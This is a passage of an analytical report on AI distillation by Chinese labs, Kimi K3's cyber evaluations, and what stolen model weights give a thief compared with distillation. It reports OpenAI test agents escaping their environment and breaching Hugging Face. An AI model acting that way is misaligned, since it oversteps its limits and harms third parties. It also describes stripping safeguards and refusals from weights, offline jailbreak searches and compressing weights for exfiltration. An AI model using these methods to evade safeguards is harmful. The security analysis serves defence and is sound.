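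Chinese officials have rejected the accusations without always denying the conduct. In April 2026 the White House circulated a memo about "industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American systems, and China's embassy called it "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. The day after the September advisory, the Chinese commerce ministry called the allegations groundless. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that the ministry also described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. The ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. Beijing had already accused American companies in July of training their models on Chinese examples, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on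 Chinese Examples* (2026).

The ministry's defence of distillation concerns whether the practice is legitimate, and doesn't depend on whether the numbers in Anthropic's post are correct. A US official told Reuters that Chinese regulators took the same line in talks in Chengdu in July, and that they said they were open to acting where the conduct amounted to theft of intellectual property but promised nothing concrete.

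### Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5

The agencies say that Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's leading public model at the time, to train Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July 2026. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, had already made this accusation on 22 July. He said Moonshot had built an internal platform for large-scale distillation that could switch quickly between ways of reaching American models, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and The Insider says it beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on several benchmarks and trailed only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

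Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, 37 days before K3, but Moonshot may have had less time than that. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* dates a restriction of Fable 5 to 12 June, and Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, said the model went public on 1 July. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* for the South China Morning Post, reported that Xian mocked the idea of training a new frontier model in "JUST 15 DAYS".

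The American officials said that Fable 5 data helped to train K3, but Xian's reply answers a different claim. A lab can spend months building a model on other data and add new data in the last weeks. Collecting the data would not have taken long, since a hundred accounts could gather a large reasoning data set within 15 days, and Anthropic saw MiniMax change teacher models within a day. Another round of fine-tuning on a set of that size is also a small job for a company able to train a model as large as K3.

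Lambert raises a more serious objection, that Fable 5 "likely had no impact" on K3. He argues that fine-tuning on a teacher's answers is only the beginning of post-training, the refinement that follows pre-training. Developers then generate and filter more examples and run extensive reinforcement learning, and these stages produce much of the final performance. Answers that arrive in the last two weeks come too late for most of this. Lambert adds that openly documented projects have struggled to adapt their methods to the strongest teachers, though he thinks Fable 5 could help later models.

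Moonshot may well have collected a lot of data from Fable 5 and used some of it, but Fable 5 is unlikely to explain why K3 was so good. The agencies also list other American models as Moonshot's teachers, among them four earlier Claude models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and data from those could have gone through the whole process.

K3 sometimes identifies itself as Claude. The Insider reports that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, found in a statistical analysis that it did so in a significant share of its answers. Lambert considers this a typical result of fine-tuning on another model's text, because a student trained to predict the next token picks up phrases that recur in the teacher's output. He thinks a student probably wouldn't pick up this habit without the teacher's reasoning text. The mistaken identity is therefore fair evidence that Moonshot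 trained K3 on Claude's text, but it doesn't show which Claude model wrote the text or how much K3 gained from it.

### How K3 performed on cyber tasks

K3's general scores are close to those of Fable 5, its alleged teacher. SCSP cites 158 for K3 and 163 for Fable 5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. K3 was much further behind in offensive cybersecurity. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model together and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

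One test was ExploitBench, which contains 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A model has to turn each flaw into a working attack and earns credit for intermediate steps. The last step is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the target. The other test, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which the institutes estimate would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The exact ExploitBench scores below come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

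| Model | ExploitBench score | Flaws turned into arbitrary code execution (of 41) | Average step reached in the network attack (of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most cyber-capable US models, on average | 76.2% | 20 | 28.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 32.2% | 0 | 17 |
| GLM-5.2, from Z.AI | 24.4% | 0 | 11 |

K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most capable American models had completed it in six and seven of ten. The institutes conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once someone gives it a way in. A real network would be harder to attack, because the simulated one has no defenders and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

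The Decoder suggests that distillation explains the pattern. Anthropic's filters block requests for advanced offensive hacking, so a data set built from Claude's answers would contain plenty of programming and very little hacking. A student model trained on it would match Claude's general ability but lack its hacking skill. If that is right, model owners can keep a dangerous ability out of distilled copies by filtering their API's answers.

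The institutes' results fit this account, but they also fit a simpler one. UK AISI reports that two American models released in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had ever seen. It also found that open models trail the leaders by four to seven months. In July, an open model would therefore have matched American models from between December and March, before the jump, and would have scored far below the leaders in hacking even if nobody had filtered anything. K3's score also reflects choices Moonshot made about its own training, such as whether to build practice tasks in writing exploits.

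The institutes tested the American models with their system-level safeguards switched off, which is also how a thief could run stolen weights. Customers in July could not buy the cyber ability measured this way, and K3 did not have it. K3 reached about 42 percent of the leading models' score on this one test, so in cyber a leading open model from an accused company remained well short of what theft of the best weights would have provided. The 42 percent is not an estimate of $f$, because nobody knows how much of K3's score came from distillation.

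### What a lag of four to seven months can show

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates each open-weight model's lag by finding earlier closed models that performed about as well. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a vulnerability or breaking a cipher, GLM-5.2 from June 2026 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In a simulated company network, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a lag of a little under seven months, while V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is weaker than Opus 4.5 and came out seven months before V4-Pro. In 2025 the institute had measured lags of six to ten months.

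UK AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests. It didn't try to get the best performance out of the open models, so it probably underestimates them slightly. Its results cover only cyber, but the general index gives a similar figure. On SCSP's approximate numbers, the American frontier rose from about 142 in January 2025 to 163 with Fable 5 in June 2026, or roughly 1.2 points a month. At that rate, K3's five-point deficit is a lag of about four months.

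The length of a lag doesn't show what caused it. One would expect Chinese labs to trail by a steady few months if they relied on distillation, since a student model can't learn from a teacher that doesn't exist yet. One would also expect this if they read the leading labs' papers, hired people who know the same methods and had fewer chips. Kratsios himself pointed to another possible cause when he accused Moonshot of obtaining restricted Nvidia chips, which would have let it do more of its own training.

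Changes in the lag are a little more informative, but the evidence is mixed. The lag measured by UK AISI shrank between 2025 and mid-2026, while the campaigns Anthropic reported grew. But Lambert thinks distillation matters less than it used to, because reinforcement learning now accounts for more of a model's final performance. The longer record on the capability index doesn't follow the campaigns closely. SCSP shows the Chinese frontier about 26 points behind the American one in September 2023, about three behind in January 2025, and about nine behind by November 2025. The gap had nearly closed before most of the reported campaigns, and it widened during a year in which, according to the agencies, several companies were distilling. American progress could have outpaced whatever they gained. SCSP warns that convergence doesn't establish causation, and that benchmarks can't separate Chinese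 labs' own progress from what they took.

CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, was the most capable Chinese model at the time but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, especially in cyber and mathematical reasoning. The agencies say that Moonshot had been distilling American models since at least mid-2025 and that mathematics was one of the skills it sought. Months of distillation had evidently not given Moonshot a decisive advantage in mathematics, at least over DeepSeek, which the agencies accuse of the same thing.

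Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports Kratsios's argument in April 2026 that gains from distillation might not last, because companies that build on distilled abilities will become vulnerable as methods of detecting and limiting distillation improve. Such limits would test whether distillation caused a lab's gains, since a lab that depended on answers from American models should fall further behind once it lost them. That test has not yet been possible. Anthropic announced stricter checks in February, but its letter about Alibaba describes a bigger campaign two months later.

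Z.AI's GLM-5.2 is a rough substitute. It performed on cyber tasks like models from before GPT-5.5's jump. If the GPT-5.5 data that the agencies describe went into it, then either Z.AI had too little time to make full use of the data, or the answers that GPT-5.5 gave customers did not contain the ability that had alarmed UK AISI.

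## Whether a lab that distills can overtake the model it copies

With Kimi K3, Moonshot came within a few months of the best American models. If distillation can help a lab get that close, it might also help the lab get ahead. Those who think it can't usually argue as follows.

1. A student can absorb a strong model's abilities only if it is already strong itself, and making it strong takes pre-training that distillation doesn't replace.
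2. The student learns only what the teacher shows it, so at best it equals the teacher.
3. By the time the student has finished training, the teacher's owner has a better model.

It is easier for a lab to overtake the model it copied than to overtake the company that made it, because the company keeps improving its models. Moonshot has probably done the first already. The American agencies name GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro among the models Moonshot distilled, and Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that K3 beat even the newer GPT-5.5, though on Moonshot's own benchmarks.

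### How much a teacher adds to a student

Fine-tuning mostly draws on what a student learned in pre-training, but a teacher can also help during pre-training itself. Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, measured how much by training students on ordinary web text and a teacher's probabilities at once:

$$\mathcal{L}=(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}+\alpha\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)$$

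Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$ is the usual loss for predicting the next token of the text, and $\alpha$ sets how much the student follows the teacher. The main student had 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 50 billion tokens. Lu and Liu paired it with 24 teachers, which had 0.7 to 8 billion parameters and had trained on 10 to 300 billion tokens. They tried several values of $\alpha$ for each teacher.

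| Model, trained on 50 billion tokens | Average accuracy on 15 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters, no teacher | 40.1% |
| 1.7 billion parameters, best teacher | about 41.8% |
| 3.8 billion parameters, no teacher | 42.2% |
| 8 billion parameters, no teacher | 43.5% |

The second figure is an estimate, because Lu and Liu report the gain as an average of percentage changes. Distilling from the best teacher improved the student slightly less than roughly doubling its size did. The student was also trained on the teacher's full probabilities, which customers of a closed model don't get. The models are tiny by current standards, but the result supports the claim that a rival still has to pay for its own pre-training.

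Lu and Liu conclude that a teacher's compatibility with the student matters more than its strength. Their largest teacher helped most when it had trained on 30 billion tokens, raising the student's accuracy by 4.3 percent. After 300 billion tokens it was a much better model, but it raised the student's accuracy by only 2.8 percent. A teacher the same size as the student, trained on 300 billion tokens, helped as much as the largest teacher did after 30 billion.

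In *Open models recap*, a July 2026 podcast, Lambert and Brand discuss why the leading open set of reasoning examples still comes from QwQ-32B, an old Alibaba model. Many researchers, including Lambert, have tried replacing its answers with those of stronger models and failed to get a better student model. Lambert isn't sure that even Claude's full reasoning traces would make an Olmo model smarter. One possible cause is that earlier training has made such students too similar to Qwen models to learn well from others. Chinese labs may have solved this, but Brand doubts that anyone would publish the solution, since it would show how they had tricked closed models into revealing their reasoning.

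Distillation may also help less when the student is nearly as good as its teacher. Kajitsuka and colleagues found that it usually helped on tasks where the teacher outscored the student by more than 30 points. It didn't reliably help on any of the three tasks with a gap of 20 to 30 points, and none of their mathematics tests had a gap above 30. If this held for large models, distillation would stop helping well before the student caught up. But they used only roughly 150 training examples per task, and a well-funded lab would collect far more and concentrate on the problems its own model gets wrong.

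Copying can also damage abilities the student already has. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) reports on a 1.7-billion-parameter student trained by specialist teachers. In tests on agent tasks, supervised fine-tuning on the outputs of 8-billion-parameter teachers recovered 99.3 percent of the specialists' skill, but the student's scores in other areas fell by 14.8 points. With teachers of the student's own size, those scores fell by 5.4 points. A lab trying to overtake the leader would have to repair that damage in areas where it may already be competitive.

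### How a student can pass its teacher

*Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats it as settled that distillation ultimately limits a student to its teacher's performance. This must be true of perfect imitation, because a student that only matches its teacher can at best become a copy. But a lab can choose which replies its student imitates.

Suppose that a teacher solves a certain kind of problem 30 percent of the time. A lab asks it for $k$ answers to each problem, checks them against the known solution, and keeps only correct ones. The chance of getting at least one correct answer is

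$$1-(1-0.3)^k$$

Suppose the teacher model has a 30 percent chance of solving a problem on each independent try. Its chance of solving the problem at least once is 51 percent with two tries, 76 percent with four and 94 percent with eight. After four tries per problem, the lab has correct solutions to about three quarters of the problems and has discarded the wrong ones. A student model that learned to produce all these solutions on its first try would easily beat the teacher. It won't learn them all, but it only has to solve 31 percent of the problems on its first try to overtake the teacher.

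The example assumes that the teacher has the same chance on every problem and that its tries are independent. If it always solved 30 percent of the problems and never solved the rest, four tries would still yield solutions to only 30 percent. Filtering therefore raises the student's limit from what the teacher usually does to what it can sometimes do. Filtering also requires a way to check answers, which is easy in mathematics and programming but hard for legal advice or a research plan. A solution can pass the check even when its reasoning is bad, and the student then copies the bad reasoning.

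A lab can also use several teachers. *Learn from Whoever Is Right* (2026) describes training one student with specialist models for different subjects. The specialist for a question's subject was right on 52.9 percent of the training questions, but at least one specialist was right on 65.7 percent. The student learns from any teacher whose answer passes a check, and it could outperform a system that sent each question to the matching specialist.

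A lab that distills several leading models could produce a student that is better overall than any of them, if each is best at something different and the student learns the best of each. According to the American agencies, the accused labs queried Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. A company that obeys its competitors' terms of service can't do this, although Musk's testimony suggests that not all companies obey them. Combining teachers from different families is difficult, however. *MOPD* (2026) describes a method of merging several specialists by matching their probabilities token by token. Training was smooth when the specialists came from the same original model as the student, but it became unstable when a stronger mathematics teacher of different origin replaced one of them. In one version, training collapsed after about 18 steps.

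With access to the teacher's probabilities, a student can even continue in the direction the teacher was moving. *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) compares a teacher with a reference model, such as the same teacher before its reinforcement learning, and has the student exaggerate the difference. If $r_k$ is the reference's probability for token $k$ and $q_k$ the teacher's, the student's target is in effect

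$$p_k\propto r_k\left(\frac{q_k}{r_k}\right)^{\lambda}$$

At $\lambda=1$ the target is the teacher itself. If reinforcement learning raised the teacher's probability for the right one of two tokens from 0.4 to 0.7, a student trained at $\lambda=2$ aims for 0.89. Values of $\lambda$ above 1 consistently did better than ordinary on-policy distillation. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) applies the same idea to improve a student using teachers weaker than itself, transferring only the difference between a better and a worse weak model. Both methods need token probabilities, so they work with a lab's own models and open-weight ones, but not with Claude through its API.

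The best-known case of a student overtaking its teacher is Claude Sonnet, which was ahead of the larger Opus for a time. Lambert raises the case in Interconnects and thinks the model was Sonnet 3.5. It came out later than Opus, so Anthropic could apply what it had learned in the meantime. Unlike an outside distiller, Anthropic could also train on any version of Opus, including unreleased ones, and see everything they produced. Lambert notes that leading labs keep some models purely for generating training data, so a student that beats the public teacher may have learned from a better, private one. Sonnet shows that a smaller model can overtake a larger one that helped to train it, but it is weaker evidence that a rival with a customer account could do so.

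### Learning from one's own attempts

Most labs train their models further with reinforcement learning after distillation, and this is the most practical way past the ceiling, since the reward comes from solving the problem and not from resembling the teacher. In a common version, the model makes a group of attempts at a problem, and training compares each attempt's reward $R_i$ with the group's average $\bar R$:

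$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\bar R}{s}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Training makes attempts with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. The attempts must come from the model in training, because the aim is to correct what that model actually does. If a lab put in another model's successful attempts instead, the student would simply learn to predict them, which is supervised fine-tuning again.

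This is why Lambert thinks distillation matters less than it used to. A few years ago, a lab could get close to the frontier by fine-tuning on a large set of a stronger model's answers, but the same answers would not get it as close now. He still thinks they help a lab entering a new field, such as research-level physics, where it needs some good examples to begin with.

Ben Thompson argues nearly the opposite in Stratechery's *Who’s Afraid of Chinese Models?*, published soon after K3's release. He says distillation helps Chinese labs more now that reinforcement learning is more important, because they can use frontier models as teachers and needn't build every training environment from scratch. Lambert took him to mean that the labs have Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 grade their models' attempts, which he said would be unaffordable. He recalls that the American company Thinking Machines used roughly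 20 to 40 million attempts in one final training run.

Price alone probably wouldn't stop a lab from using a frontier model as a grader. Suppose each attempt ran to 50,000 tokens and the grader wrote 500 tokens in reply (both figures are invented). At the prices Thompson gives for GPT-5.6 Sol, grading 30 million attempts would cost about 8 million dollars, which a company that can train a model of K3's size could probably find. Lambert's other objections are stronger. Frontier models are slow enough to hold up the training, and a lab's own specialised grader might do just as well. The provider would also have a good chance of noticing such a run, because it would receive 1.5 trillion tokens. Lambert estimates that the Moonshot and MiniMax campaigns together came to 150 to 400 billion.

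The blogger addxorrol (2026) gives a better reason to think that distillation still matters when reinforcement learning dominates. If the leader's model solves a problem once in a hundred tries, collecting ten different solutions takes about a thousand attempts. Once the leader has trained on those solutions and sells a model that succeeds nine times in ten, a rival can get ten solutions with about eleven queries. The rival skips most of the search, but only on problems the leader's model already solves. On harder problems, it has to do as much searching as the leader would.

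Distillation can also make the rival's own search possible. When every attempt in a group fails, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that problem. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) makes the general point that reinforcement learning needs a model with some real chance of success at the start. With eight attempts per problem, a model that succeeds 1 percent of the time will have at least one success in only 8 percent of groups. If distillation first raised its success rate to 30 percent, 94 percent of groups would have at least one success. DeepSeek showed with R1-Zero, an experimental predecessor of R1, that a large base model can learn to reason without being distilled first, so distillation saves time but isn't essential.

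Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training*, compared on-policy distillation and reinforcement learning on two small students. Distillation raised the scores quickly, but they soon levelled off and sometimes fell. Reinforcement learning was slower but kept improving the students. This suggests distilling first and switching to reinforcement learning later. But when they combined the two in equal parts, performance declined late in training, perhaps because imitation had tied the student too closely to its teacher. They didn't test whether a student that stops imitating can then move away from its teacher. Their own method avoids this problem by letting the teacher influence only the student's successful attempts, but it also requires the teacher's probabilities.

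The evidence so far suggests that distillation is the cheaper way to get abilities that another model already has, as with the models distilled from R1, while reinforcement learning can take a model beyond those abilities. Distilling gives a lab a better starting point for reinforcement learning but no other advantage in it.

### The leader's head start

Even a student that surpasses its teacher may find that the teacher is out of date. Epoch AI makes this point about copying methods. If a poorer lab knew exactly how a new model worked on the day of its release, it would still need perhaps three months to train its own, and the leaders would improve during that time. If the leader gains $g$ points a month and the follower needs $\tau$ months, the follower overtakes only if its own work adds more than

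$$\Delta=g\,\tau$$

points beyond what it copied. At the frontier's recent pace of about 1.2 points a month on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a three-month delay costs 3.6 points. K3's deficit was five.

A follower can shorten the delay because fine-tuning takes much less time than pre-training. Brand says Z.AI now releases a better GLM model every month or two. But a short cycle leaves less time for filtering the data and reinforcement learning, which is why Lambert thinks Fable 5 arrived too late to matter for K3. A follower could also top the public rankings for a few weeks by releasing its model just before the leader's next one, even though the leader already has a better model in testing.

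Companies with the best models and the most chips can also use those models to speed up their own research. Epoch AI thinks this advantage is perhaps noticeable now but not decisive, and that this will probably change within a few years. With a larger $g$, the same training delay would leave the distilling lab further behind.

### Three routes for a lab with a tenth of the computing

Each of Epoch AI's three routes has something that favours the poorer lab and something that favours the leaders.

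| Route | What favours the poorer lab | What favours the leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Invent better methods | Scarcity rewards efficiency, and a failed experiment at small scale is cheaper | Most computing goes on experiments; some methods pay off more at larger scale; OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice what DeepSeek does |
| Copy the leaders' methods | No need to pay for the leaders' research; academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months | Copying takes time and experiments; the leaders can copy in return |
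| Train on the leaders' outputs | Several times less computing for similar broad abilities | The student still needs its own reinforcement learning; the leaders can withhold their best models |

A lab that copies methods or outputs ends up with what the leaders already have, so only invention gives it a real chance of overtaking them. Combining several companies' models is a partial exception, but nobody has shown that it works at the frontier. The richer labs also have a better record of invention. DeepSeek has produced important methods, including a form of attention that uses less memory, but Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Google developed the largest advances, such as modern language models and reasoning models.

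Epoch AI also observes that catching up makes it easier to overtake later. Suppose the leader has 1,000 units of computing a year and uses 600 of them on new ideas. A follower has 100 units and needs 80 to reach the current frontier, which leaves 20 for its own ideas. If distillation lets it catch up using only 20, it has 80 left. These numbers are invented, but Epoch AI considers a fourfold reduction plausible. The follower still has less than a seventh of the leader's computing for new ideas, but four times what it had before. Interconnected's *why do some chinese ai labs distill* suggests that letting rivals distill a little might keep them behind, but this would hold only if they used the computing they saved on something other than research.

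Epoch AI doubts that the savings from distillation would be enough for a lab to overtake the model it copies, though a breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models could change that. Moonshot's costs are also a poor guide to the cost of overtaking. Lambert recalls a Moonshot engineer saying that it helps to be only catching up, because the lab doesn't have to push the frontier itself. A lab that got ahead would lose this advantage and have no better model to query.

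## What stolen weights give that distillation cannot

A lab that distills needs a strong model of its own to start from and access to a better one to learn from. A thief who copies the weights needs neither, because the file is the finished model. If the weights would be worth $V$ to a rival and a distilled model $fV$, theft is worth $(1-f)V$ more than distillation. The freedom to run and alter the model doesn't add to this difference, because a distiller has the same freedom with its own model.

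### The complete model at once

A thief with the weights, the model's architecture and enough computing power to run it has all of the model's capabilities as soon as the copying ends. By contrast, even DeepSeek's best distilled model scored about a tenth lower than its teacher, R1, and distilled models probably fall further behind on factual recall.

A thief also skips most of the work of distillation. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes OpenAI's February 2026 memo to Congress, which describes Chinese companies generating synthetic data, cleaning it on a large scale and then training on preferences in the style of reinforcement learning. These steps take time, and Claude Fable 5's answers probably came too late to help Kimi K3 much. With Fable 5's weights, Moonshot could have run the model from the first day.

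### Abilities that customers cannot buy

Providers hold back some of what their models can do by training them to refuse certain requests and by running filters, which are separate programs that block dangerous prompts and replies. The refusals are in the weights, but a thief can remove the filters by not running them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls this trivial for anyone who has the model. The paper is about models that developers publish, but the same applies to stolen ones.

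Filters also block legitimate users. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. Hugging Face asked proprietary AI models to help analyse the attack, but their guardrails blocked the requests, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*. The Indian Express' *OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol escaped test environment, breached Hugging Face during evaluation* (2026) reports that it then turned to GLM, a Chinese open-weight model. With the weights of a leading American model, the investigators could have run that model without a filter.

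Safeguards can keep most of a dangerous ability out of a distilled model. In Kaunismaa and colleagues' experiments, for example, student models trained on a safeguarded model's answers recovered only about 40 percent of a capability gap in chemistry. Kimi K3's weak hacking scores may be another example, but nobody knows how much of its ability came from distillation.

Refusals take slightly more effort to remove. Casper and colleagues say that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that people have already made thousands of open-weight models with the safeguards disabled. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, add that the cost is minimal and that even well-meaning users can weaken safeguards by accident. But a distiller can also fine-tune the safeguards out of a student model, or delete the refusals from its training data, so the thief's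 only advantage here is having a stronger model.

A developer can limit the dangerous knowledge in stolen weights by filtering it out of the pre-training data. Casper and colleagues cite successes in reducing models' knowledge of topics related to biological weapons, including a filtering method that needed less than 1 percent of the computing used for training. They also cite evidence that filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. Whether filtering can work for hacking is an open question, because attackers and defenders need closely related skills.

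### Use without an owner

A customer's access depends on the owner, who can read the traffic, set quotas, change the model or close the account. Anthropic could count the exchanges it attributes to Chinese labs only because they passed through its own servers. Casper and colleagues give the example of GPT-4o, which OpenAI updated in April 2025. Outside evaluators found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It couldn't do the same with its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which has over 3 million downloads a month, because users keep their copies, as a thief would keep stolen weights.

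Law-abiding customers also worry about losing access. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Schiff, August 2026) warns that customers and allies will plan around American models if they can't predict whether they will lose access without notice. A foreign army or intelligence service has far more reason to worry, and so a stronger reason to want the weights.

Independence from the owner is a modest advantage of theft for a company that wants to sell its own model. A distiller depends on the owner only while collecting data, and afterwards nobody else can monitor or switch off the student. The distiller does have to query the owner's model again for each new ability, and the owner may have closed its account by then. The advantage is larger for someone planning an attack, who could use the strongest model in secret instead of a weaker student. The attacker could also search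 offline for prompts that get past the safeguards of the version the owner still sells, and the owner would never see the failed attempts.

### A starting point for training, and a better teacher

A thief who has the finished weights can continue training where the owner stopped. Brown, Rivera and colleagues tested how much that starting point matters in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026). They gave the same billion-token training to a damaged copy of Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model from Alibaba, and to a network with random weights. On MMLU, a four-choice test of academic knowledge, the damaged copy reached 54.9 percent, against 56.5 for the original. The random network scored 25.6 percent, about what guessing would score. The training used about 0.01 percent as many tokens as Alibaba had used to pre-train the model, so nearly all of the copy's knowledge was already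 in the weights.

A distiller has to supply its own pre-trained model, because even a teacher's full output probabilities don't seem to replace pre-training. A thief can go straight to reinforcement learning on the stolen model's own attempts, most of which will succeed on problems that a weaker model would rarely solve.

The thief may also want to distill the stolen model, either to make a smaller one that is cheaper to run or to improve a model the thief already has. A thief can compute the teacher's probability for every token at every position, which a text-only API doesn't return. The thief can also read the numbers that pass between the model's layers, called activations, and train the student to reproduce them:

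$$\mathcal{L}=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)+\beta\,\lVert A\,h^{S}-h^{T}\rVert^{2}$$

Here $q$ and $p$ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities, as before. The lists $h^{T}$ and $h^{S}$ are the activations at a chosen layer of each model, $A$ is a matrix that converts the student's width to the teacher's, and $\beta$ sets how much the second term counts. A teacher with a width of 4,096 supplies 4,096 numbers per token at each layer, whereas a sampled token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 16.6 bits. The thief also sees the full reasoning trace, and can use methods that need the teacher's probabilities, such as on-policy distillation, if the student uses the stolen model's tokenizer.

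How much full access to the teacher would improve a student is uncertain. DeepSeek's best student came close to R1's test scores after training on text alone, so the extra information can't add much on those tests. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of text-only and full-access distillation with a frontier teacher. The most likely benefit is needing less data and computing, and perhaps better transfer of whatever rarely shows up in the teacher's text.

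### Limits on what a thief gains

A thief needs chips to run a stolen model. Brown and colleagues assume that a model like GPT-4 has 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits each, or 3.6 terabytes. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so one copy of the weights would fill 45 of these chips. Storing the weights at 4 bits each would cut that to 12. Neither count includes the memory needed for the calculation itself.

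One running copy of a stolen model is enough for most misuse but far too little for a business. If each group of 12 chips produced 5,000 tokens a second across all users (an invented figure), it would produce 432 million tokens a day, which is plenty for planning an attack. Serving 100 million people ten pages of text each a day would take more than 1,500 such groups, or about 18,500 chips. A company short of chips would therefore gain much less from the theft than an intelligence service would. The company could distill the stolen model into a smaller one, but would lose some of its capability.

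A stolen copy also loses its lead over time. UK AISI found that open-weight models trail the leading models in cyber ability by four to seven months, so a model stolen on its release day would stay ahead of what anyone can download for about that long. On 30 September, *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* (Ahmed, 2026) reported on Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.AI. If GLM-5.3 does match Claude Mythos Preview, which came out in April, a thief who took Mythos then would have had five or six months' lead in hacking over anyone relying on open-weight models. Anthropic's report criticises GLM-5.3's weak safeguards, though as a competitor Anthropic has reason to stress the danger. Losing the lead matters less for misuse than for competition, since a model that can help with a biological weapon can still do so after better models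 appear.

A thief doesn't get the next model or the method for making it. Özcan and colleagues point out that people who have a model's weights still can't reproduce it from scratch without the training code and data. The thief can extend the stolen model but can't train a larger version or correct a mistake made early in pre-training, and has to break in again to get the successor. A distiller has an easier time with successors, because it can query each new model as soon as the owner puts it on sale.

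Stealing algorithmic secrets has almost the opposite strengths to stealing weights. Someone who steals a lab's training methods doesn't get a working model and still has to spend months training one. But the methods apply to every later model, and the thief can combine them with other research. They suit a lab with many chips and good researchers, whereas weights suit a group that has few of either. Methods are also easier to take out of a lab, and their owner can't watermark them. Stealing both would be worth more than stealing either alone, because the thief could use the current model while training the next.

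A thief could also face serious consequences if discovered. A student model that calls itself Claude is only suggestive evidence of distillation, but weights that match the original are close to proof of theft, so a company could hardly publish stolen weights or let outsiders inspect them. On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) included "Impose Costs on Illicit Extraction" in its recommendations on Chinese AI models. Distillers may face such penalties too, but a government would have a simpler case against a thief. An intelligence service that uses the stolen model in secret has much less to fear.

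### Getting the file out

The size of the weights helps protect them. A reasoning data set of ten billion tokens is about 45 gigabytes of text, made up of replies that the service is meant to send. A thief taking the weights has to move 80 times as much data, 3.6 terabytes by Brown and colleagues' figure, and none of it has a legitimate reason to leave. RAND's example of a limit for SL4 is 5 percent of the weights' size per year, so moving the whole file would take 20 years.

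Such limits are harder to apply to a popular service. On Brown and colleagues' assumptions, 100 million users reading ten pages a day would receive 3 terabytes of text daily, nearly the size of the weight file. An owner therefore has to limit each server separately and check that the outgoing data is the model's text. Brown and colleagues also found that an attacker willing to repair the copy afterwards can compress the weights far more than is usual, which could shorten the transfer from months to days.

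They recommend strict upload limits as one of the simplest and most effective defences. They also suggest keeping the language model's servers apart from systems that produce images or voice, which need much more bandwidth. They tested three changes to the weights themselves. One, training the weights to resist compression, made them only 3 to 10 percent harder to compress. Another, rearranging the weights at intervals so that pieces taken at different times don't fit together, failed against an attacker who could put them back into a standard order.

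The third, a hidden watermark that records where and when a copy was made, worked best. Adding it took a tenth of a second per layer, and it survived ordinary fine-tuning, though Brown and colleagues didn't test it against someone trying to erase it. A watermark helps an owner identify a stolen model and trace where the copy came from, which makes discovery a more serious threat to the thief, but it doesn't prevent theft. None of the network limits would stop an insider who can plug in a storage drive, a case they leave out.

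### The public record of weight thefts

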